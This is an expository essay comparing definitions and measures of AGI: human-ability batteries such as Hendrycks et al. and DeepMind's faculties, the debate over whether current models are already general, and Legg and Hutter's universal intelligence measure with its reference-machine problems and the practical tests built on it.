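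For example, ten fibres carrying one bit each can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Each pattern can have a yes or a no, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had learned a new function every second for a hundred years, together they would have learned about 3 × 10²⁰. Written as a decimal, their share of the total would have more than 280 zeros after the decimal point before the first other digit.

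However, a person could compute any one of these functions. Each is a list of 1,024 answers, which someone could write in a notebook and look up. People cover only a tiny fraction of the functions because there are too many to get through in the time they have.

With longer inputs, some functions are out of reach for computers as well as people. A list of answers for every 300-bit input would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No brain or computer could store such a list unless the answers followed a pattern. More generally, a system with N bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states, so it can hold at most 2ᴺ different functions. Every finite system, including any SAI, therefore fails LeCun's test.

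Nearly all the missing functions are also patternless. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound on how many strings a program can shorten. By that bound, at most about one in 500,000 of the 1,024-answer lists has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the list itself. No learner can predict the rest of a patternless list from part of it, so a mind better than a person's would fail at this too.

LeCun similarly told Manyika that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random. He rightly concluded that no system can solve every problem. But this doesn't show that people can solve only a few of the problems that do have a pattern. To judge that, one would have to exclude the random functions and see how well people do on the rest.

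### Universal, broad and general

LeCun and his co-authors claim that humans aren't universal, that the human range is narrow, and that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence. The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

Humans clearly aren't universal, and Hassabis agrees. Their finite memory and time are enough to show this, even without the No Free Lunch theorem. But every animal and machine is limited in the same way, so this can't be a reason to prefer SAI to AGI.

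The claim that the human range is narrow has much less support. Chess shows a low ceiling on one skill, the rewired optic nerve is a thought experiment about one part of the brain, and the counting argument mostly counts random functions. The SAI paper describes humans as able to do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", but says they adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Our evolutionary ancestors never needed to do calculus or land a 747. Either the evolved range includes these tasks and is therefore very wide, or people can adapt well beyond it.

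Better evidence that human intelligence is narrow would be a long list of problems that other learners can solve but people can't, however long they try. Each problem would need a simple pattern and plenty of examples. The SAI paper suggests some possible entries, such as statistical problems with very many variables. Naming them also weakens the claim that people can't perceive their own blind spots. The length of the full list is unknown. On present evidence, people are very broad compared with a calculator or a chess program, but nobody has measured how much of the set of learnable problems they cover.

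Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with", and that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A comment on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* calls a reasonable version of his position a purely terminological complaint, and "not a crazy one".

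The complaint is fair when people use "general" without saying over what range. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also argues from the No Free Lunch theorem that any claim that a system can learn in general depends on an assumed set of tasks, whether or not anyone states it. But "general" needn't mean "unlimited". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. Chollet already uses the word in this limited sense.

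LeCun's alternative terms also have problems. At Meta he used "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in both animals and humans, a description that doesn't specify how broad that intelligence is. He told Manyika that he preferred "artificial super intelligence" for advanced systems because it assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence, but superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with humans.

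## Measuring AI against a battery of human abilities

There are good reasons to measure machines against human intelligence, even if it covers only part of what it is possible to learn. People are the one example of broad intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so any definition, whatever its mathematical merits, must rank them above a pocket calculator. Psychologists also have more than a century of experience in testing people. Finally, most jobs are designed for people, so a machine's weaknesses relative to humans are a reasonable guide to where it will fail at work.

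### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, scores AI systems from 0% to 100% by comparing their abilities with those of humans. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". The authors based their list of such an adult's abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

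The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose many people take a set of tests. Their vocabulary scores will probably correlate with their general knowledge scores, and less strongly with their scores at rotating shapes in their heads. A psychologist would infer that the first two tests draw on a shared ability and the third on a different one. Psychologists have used many such studies to arrange abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, and the middle layer has a smaller number of broad abilities. The top layer is general intelligence, or g, which is included because people who do well in one broad area tend to do well in the others.

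Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted ten broad areas of human ability, weighted them equally and left out physical skills. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the difference between nominal and real interest rates | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
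| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
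| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new memories because it could not keep learning from experience after its training ended. It read, wrote and calculated quickly but was slow with images and sound, so it scored only 3 for speed. In memory retrieval, it got none of the four points for not making up facts.

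In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published a score for a model released in 2026. Some of GPT-5's low scores probably no longer reflect what current AI can do. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe how quickly vision was already improving. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance of a company releasing a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

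Only a small part of the score depends on learning something new. Storing memories is worth 10 points, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth 4, and a task called "adaptation" is worth 1. In the adaptation task, the test-taker sorts cards and has to discover the unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A system could lose all 15 points and still score 85%. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation.

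### What an average can hide

Consider two imaginary systems. One scores 8 in every area, for a total of 80. The other scores 10 in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, 9 in reasoning and working memory, 8 in retrieval, vision, hearing and speed, and 0 in storing memories. Its total is

3 × 10 + 2 × 9 + 4 × 8 + 0 = 80

The totals are equal, although someone would have to explain a project to the second system again every morning.

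Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that an overall score can hide a serious weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They weighted the areas equally to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. A score of 100%, which counts as AGI, can't hide a weakness because it requires full marks in every area. But every model so far has only a partial score, and even a system that passed Khoja's 95% mark could be missing almost half the points in one area.

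Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with one that penalises uneven scores. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas, the result is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak areas more heavily. At p = ½, the first imaginary system still gets 80%, but the second falls to about 72%. At p = 0, M(p) becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% figure comes from an earlier version of the definition.

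However, the lower figures depend on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth to keep the formula working, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth instead would have given about 39%, even though the model's memory would be the same. Publishing the ten scores separately avoids having to choose a replacement value.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

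Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rank systems against people more directly, mostly by percentile. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. At the top level, "Superhuman", a system outperforms everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of the time at the "Emerging" level, Fortune (2024) reported.

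The follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describes ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The learning faculty includes learning from rewards, from practice and from watching others.

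*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google announced in March 2026 along with a competition to build tests, proposes giving a system unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties. Researchers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of them the system beat in each faculty. The paper does not combine the ten results into a total. It contains no results for real systems because many of the tests don't exist yet. Learning is one of the areas with large gaps, so the framework can't yet show how well any model learns compared with people.

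The two frameworks treat tools differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors call workarounds "capability contortions", such as feeding a model very long documents because it has no lasting memory, or having it search the web because its recall is unreliable. DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. They admit that, oddly, a model would then seem to become more intelligent when someone improved the software around it.

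### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence. Their article appeared in *Nature* in February, four months after Hendrycks and his co-authors scored GPT-5 at 57%.

They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for competence across many fields and depth within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a design like the human brain. Their evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. They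 judged that the best models had already passed the first two. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because their standards differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that GPT-5 fails the well-educated-adult standard because that standard requires parity in every area. Chen and colleagues' standard requires ability in almost all tasks, so it allows a serious gap. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares models' forgetting of earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Most people would agree about a patient who could still reason and hold a conversation, but an employer hiring for a year-long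 project would have good reason to care about the memory loss.

Chen and colleagues also deny that inefficient learning means less intelligence. In a passage that another commenter quotes, they say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good as one who needed a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably do better at an unfamiliar game, and Chollet and the proponents of SAI want to measure that difference.

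The philosopher Daniel Story objects that the article defines AGI by human abilities but dismisses the need for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". Controlling a body is arguably one of the things human minds do. The authors could reply that this ability isn't essential to intelligence, but they would then need to explain what is, and "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" doesn't explain it. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

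Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, altogether rejects inferring intelligence from behaviour. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Unpublished questions would expose any table small enough to build, so the example is less of a problem for testing than for the definition. But Maudlin argues that good answers are stronger evidence of intelligence when they come from a person, because people already know that human answers come from a human mind. That argument applies to every test in a psychologist's battery.

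### Whether human ability areas fit machines

A score means the same thing in two groups only if the test measures the same ability in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that nobody should treat machine and human scores as equivalent without checking for it. Human questionnaires often fail such checks when given to language models. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the models' answers often cluster by the direction in which items are scored rather than by the trait the items are meant to measure. Ability tests may pass more often, since they have right answers.

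Tests of human abilities can still mislead when given to AI models. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The test mainly measures reasoning in adults with good eyesight, but to a large extent it measured vision in those models, so blaming their low scores on poor reasoning would have identified the wrong weakness.

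*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also provides some direct evidence about how machine abilities vary together, by treating language models as if they were people taking a set of tests. Among 19 models with results on the same five tests, a single number for each model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40–60% for people. The figure for models is higher partly because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which makes all the scores rise together.

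On a set of four tests, one number accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but for only 64% after September 2024, when models that reason step by step arrived. The later group contained just four models, so this is weak evidence that their abilities had become less correlated. Krakauer also reports a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one number accounted for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the scores reflected acquired knowledge and found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

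The ten areas can still be useful as a checklist. A model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a limitation, however its abilities are organised. But nobody has shown that machines have the same ten abilities as people, and there is little reason to think that each makes up a tenth of a machine's intelligence.

### Which people, and which abilities

Definitions that use a human standard differ in which people they compare AI against. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. DeepMind's percentiles partly address this problem by showing where a system falls within a range of people.

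One of DeepMind's hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which is a much higher standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, about one in eleven would. A system could therefore fail to be "human-level" in this sense and still have more balanced abilities than most people in the sample.

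Scales based on human abilities also can't measure abilities beyond them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser pulses, and leaves them for later versions. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, so a later model that solves research problems can't score higher there. DeepMind's "Superhuman" level includes tasks beyond any human ability, but percentiles can't grade performance on those tasks, because any system that makes some progress on one outperforms everyone. Scales based on what a task demands would avoid this limit.

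Hendrycks and his co-authors defend the human standard by calling people "the only existing example of general intelligence". That is a good reason to check a definition against people, but it doesn't justify ending the scale at human ability. Two of the Celsius scale's reference points come from water, but the scale also works at temperatures where water is ice or steam.

Using humans as the single example also makes it hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out movement but include reaction time, while Chen and colleagues treat speed as inessential. Studying people can't settle whether intelligence requires speed, because people have both. Other animals may help, and Krakauer cites evidence that mice, too, have a general factor linking their performance on different tests.

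## Universal intelligence: scoring an agent over all computable environments

An intelligence scale can extend past human ability if its units don't come from people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their units on the theory of computation. They wanted one measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and prediction programs, which IQ can't provide because it only ranks a person against other people. They drew on definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

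### From goals to rewards

Some agents, such as flies, can't be told what their goal is, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player should notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of this method, which is that an agent may score badly either because it couldn't solve the problem or because it never worked out what the problem was.

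Adding up the rewards raises the question of how much to value patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has a total of 36 and the first agent has about 90, but the explorer takes the lead after round 640.

The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 rounds away counts for less than 1% of its original value. But the choice of factor determines how far ahead an intelligent agent should look, and looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a setting, so they allowed only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays. This limit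 also stops any single environment from adding an infinite amount to an agent's score.

Under this rule, an environment that runs forever can't keep giving the same reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent has two actions and must alternate between them, and a correct choice in round k earns 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that earned nothing for the first ten rounds would have missed 99.9% of the reward. The score in environments like this one depends almost entirely on how quickly the agent learns, while in others the rewards come late and a slow start lowers the score only slightly.

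### The formula

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer program can simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they couldn't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best.

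Intelligence tests for people already rely on this principle. If a question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Test writers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

An agent that expects simple patterns can sometimes do worse than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who answers "yes" gets the note, so by the thirteenth round a sensible player will always say "yes". But the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in that round, so a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. To avoid rewarding such luck, the measure averages performance over all the environments, and those in which simple patterns continue have more of the total weight.

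The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, just as it halves the chance of producing a particular program by tossing coins, which is 1 in 2¹⁰ for a ten-bit program. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply because the weights are unequal.

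### Simple agents and a perfect one

Υ can't be calculated exactly because K can't be, but Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks near the bottom because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight, and fails everywhere else. A much cruder program, which records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and usually repeats it, ranks higher because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

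The crude program can't solve the alternating game, because it doesn't remember its last move. A version that remembers two rounds can, so it ranks higher. But this version considers only the next reward, so it fails at a game based on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward for sliding down, and climbing gives none, so the agent rests. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb, so it ranks higher again.

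No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, when the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with weight 2^(−K). After each round, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted the latest observation and reward well, and rejects those that the evidence rules out. It then considers every possible course of future events and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

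No computer could run AIXI, even if K were computable, because it would have to consider far too many possible futures. AIXI is still useful in theory as the top of the scale, like the best human on a percentile scale. Legg and Hutter didn't know how far below it people would score. They noted that much of the brain processes information from the human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

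The formula doesn't separate adaptability from other sources of success. Fast learners do well because they start collecting reward sooner, but an agent that already has the answers does even better. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of stored answers could score as highly as a brilliant learner, and they say they don't care which one an agent is. They also ignore how much computation an agent uses. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

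### Reversing a ranking

K depends on the programming language used as the reference machine. An example with three environments and two agents shows why this matters. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two, while Agent B earns 0 in the first and 1 in each of the other two.

| Environment | Complexity in language X | Weight | Complexity in language Y | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
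|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

In language X, A scores 2⁻² = 0.25 and B scores 2⁻⁵ + 2⁻⁸, or about 0.035, so A appears seven times as intelligent as B. In language Y, A scores 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and B scores 2⁻⁵ + 2⁻², or about 0.281. Now B appears 72 times as intelligent as A, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

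This can happen even with two ordinary programming languages. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, which is built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs in Lisp and therefore a large weight. Prolog is built around logical rules, so it gives more weight to environments with a logical structure.

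A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of language can change K, but the weights can still change greatly. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with the help of a translator, so switching languages changes K by no more than the translator's length. For a string of a million digits, a few hundred bits make little difference. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so the six-bit changes in the example multiplied or divided a weight by 64. Even a very short translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

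### How bad the dependence can get

Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008; shorter version 2009) that an unbiased measure requires restricting the choice of machine. The proof shows how to construct a machine that favours any chosen environment. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" produces the favoured environment, and the programs for all other environments must begin with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, the other environments together have less than a thousandth of the weight. An agent's score is then half its reward in the favoured environment, plus less than 0.001. If that environment is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue scores at least 0.5, and no agent can score more than 0.001 higher.

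Hutter later co-wrote an even more damaging analysis of the measure he had helped create. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) began with AIXI, whose starting weights also depend on a reference machine. They took an arbitrary policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "do nothing", and described an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after a single departure from it. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

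An AIXI with these weights may never discover that the threat is empty, because as long as it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. Suppose the normal environments together have 1% as much weight as the punishing one. The expected reward from disobeying is then at most about 0.01, because AIXI gets any reward only if the punishment doesn't exist. Obeying is better whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, which may be true of even a very poor policy. Leike and Hutter call this set of weights the "dogmatic prior".

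With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different machine defines the measure. Leike and Hutter named this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". One can also leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure against it. If 99% of the weight goes to an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's first move and full reward after any other first move, AIXI will score at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different move will score at least 0.99. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. For agents with a limited lifetime, there is also a machine on which they all get the same score.

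A bad choice of machine does much less harm to programs that only make predictions. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence is given the right answer whether or not its guess was correct, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, observes the results only of the actions it takes. Making AIXI explore more can correct its bad starting weights, but Leike and Hutter point out that it must then try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

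Leike and Hutter prove that, when the measure covers all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whatever an agent does, some environments reward its choices and punish any others. If one agent did have such an advantage, no choice of weights could rank it below the other. Combined with Hibbard's construction, their result means that changing the machine can reverse the order of any two agents, unless the two earn the same reward everywhere.

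### The search for a natural machine

These proofs use machines that nobody would choose for a test, so a good rule for excluding them might make the measure workable. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity. This would exclude a machine with chess built in, but many simple machines would remain.

Markus Müller looked for a way to treat all machines evenly. His method amounts to moving at random from machine to machine, with a higher chance of moving to one that the current machine can imitate with a short program. If the share of time spent on each machine settled in the long run, those shares would give neutral weights. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable shares exist.

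They also consider accepting a machine only if it and an agreed reference machine can run each other's programs with short translators. They acknowledge that this moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine. The test also might not exclude the bad machines. By their figures, a dogmatic machine that leaves normal environments about 1% of the weight needs only seven extra bits to run the agreed machine's programs. The translator that lets the agreed machine run the dogmatic machine's programs can also be short if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing".

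Hibbard gave up on a purely abstract answer and proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, with minimum and maximum program lengths. Small changes in an agent's actions would then usually produce small changes in the results, as they often do in the physical world. Legg and Veness similarly suggested that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in reality.

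### A machine or a person as the yardstick

Legg and Hutter defend their measure as independent of culture and species because every proposed model of computation can compute the same things. This is a good argument for which environments to include in the sum, since they are the same in every programming language, but it doesn't apply to the weights, which vary with the language.

In the worst case, depending on a reference machine is a greater fault than depending on humans. If the machine can be chosen freely, an agent that does nothing can rank above a working scientist, which no definition based on people could allow.

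The fault may be easier to manage in practice. A tester can publish the reference machine, and anyone can then repeat the calculation with a different one to see whether the ranking holds. Repeating a test with a different human species is much harder. A score on a published machine also does not change when a new group of people takes the test.

The larger worry is how people would choose the machine. If they try several and keep the one that ranks people above simple programs, they are relying on human judgement to set the ranking. Choosing a machine that resembles the physical world is a better option, because crows and robots live in that world too, but someone must still decide whether to model an office, a forest or the sea floor. Hibbard concedes that any definition of intelligence depends on intuitions people develop by using their minds in the physical world.

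### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Hutter offered their formula as a definition of intelligence and left the test for later. They compared it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, though a real test can check for only some patterns. If passing the tests defined randomness, someone could design a sequence with a pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random.

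The approximation by Legg and Veness turns the formula into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Instead of calculating K, they generate programs at random. Since each additional bit halves a program's chance of coming up, short programs appear more often and the weighting takes care of itself. The estimate is then a plain average:

estimated Υ(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

where Vᵢ is the reward that the agent earned in the i-th sampled program. This avoids an enormous amount of work. An earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a program with just 15 symbols.

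Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. They added a ninth symbol that produces random values, so that environments could involve chance. In each round, the environment program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in any round, which removed about a tenth of them, and programs that never read an action or never returned anything. They also ran every program a second time with its rewards' signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

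Three of the six agents tested use versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation and corrects the relevant entry after every step. The agents ranked in the following order when each trial lasted 100,000 rounds.

| Place | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns to predict the environment and simulates possible futures; a rough, computable version of AIXI |
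| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| 5 | Freq | Mostly repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random and scores 0 |

Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which needed much more computation. Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test behaves sensibly. This is reasonable evidence, since nothing in the sampling forced it. But the results matched their expectations for six agents, none of them very capable, and may still be wrong for agents about which they have no firm opinion.

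In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost first place, while the other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI learns slowly but ends up with the best understanding of its environment. This is awkward for anyone interested in adaptability, because whether it counts as the best agent depends on the length of the trial. Legg and Hutter limited total reward to avoid having to choose a trial length. Legg and Veness had to choose one anyway, because nobody can tell in advance whether a random program will stay within the limit.

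Legg and Veness got much the same results, including the same ranking, when they made small changes to the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the program's memory tape instead of 5, and swapped the order in which the program returned rewards and observations. However, these are variations on a single language, and the worked example above needed two languages with quite different short programs. Legg and Veness call their result one data point and say that others should try more machines.

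### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would work for an ape, a child or a program, at any level of ability and any speed. An examiner should be able to stop the test at any moment and still get a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran. They concluded that sampling randomly from Legg and Hutter's distribution wouldn't be enough.

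Their main objection is that the distribution puts almost all the weight on trivial environments. By their estimate, about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have around 95% of the total weight. A genius who was careless with very simple things would score badly. Hibbard makes a related point about Occam's razor, which favours short programs as explanations of data. An intelligence test uses programs as questions instead, and longer ones are usually harder. With infinitely many environments, though, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

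Choosing environments with a high K doesn't guarantee hard problems either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment in which only one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n actions leads to a complicated region, and the rest of the environment is simple. With n = 20, an agent that acts at random has about one chance in a million of reaching that region. Legg and Hutter similarly mention a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

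The redesigned test keeps only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random should average zero. The score is the average reward per step, because a running total of positive rewards would grow with time even if the agent learned nothing. The test also adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent, as some computerised exams do for people.

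Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K, which nobody can compute, with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. A search can find the program with the lowest complexity because it can drop any program once its running time pushes its complexity above that of one already found.

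Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the C-test, which asks people to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But others then showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which cast doubt on using sequence puzzles for machines. An interactive test has the advantage of requiring the subject to explore and plan as well as spot patterns.

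### Twenty people and Q-learning

The team soon tried a simplified version of the new test on people and a machine. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues recruited 20 students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person took a test of seven exercises, and a standard Q-learning program took the same 20 tests.

Every exercise took place in a world of three to nine cells, with certain moves available from each cell. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, but the subject didn't know at first which was which. The best approach was to identify Good and then follow it. The smallest world allowed 20 steps and the largest 80, and a complete test of 350 steps was designed to take a person about 20 minutes.

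The researchers tried not to favour people. They used abstract symbols for Good and Evil, because people would have recognised Evil from a picture such as a skull. They also avoided an ordinary grid of squares, because humans and many other animals have built-in abilities for navigating that kind of space (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*).

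On a scale from −1 to 1, people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), but with only 20 people, that doesn't prove the two were equal. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from an advantage of about 0.05 for people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. That interval rules out the large human lead that most readers would have expected.

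People and Q-learning both earned less reward as the patterns of Good and Evil became more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The scores therefore reflected difficulty for both, but they did not distinguish university researchers from Q-learning, a short program that fills in a table.

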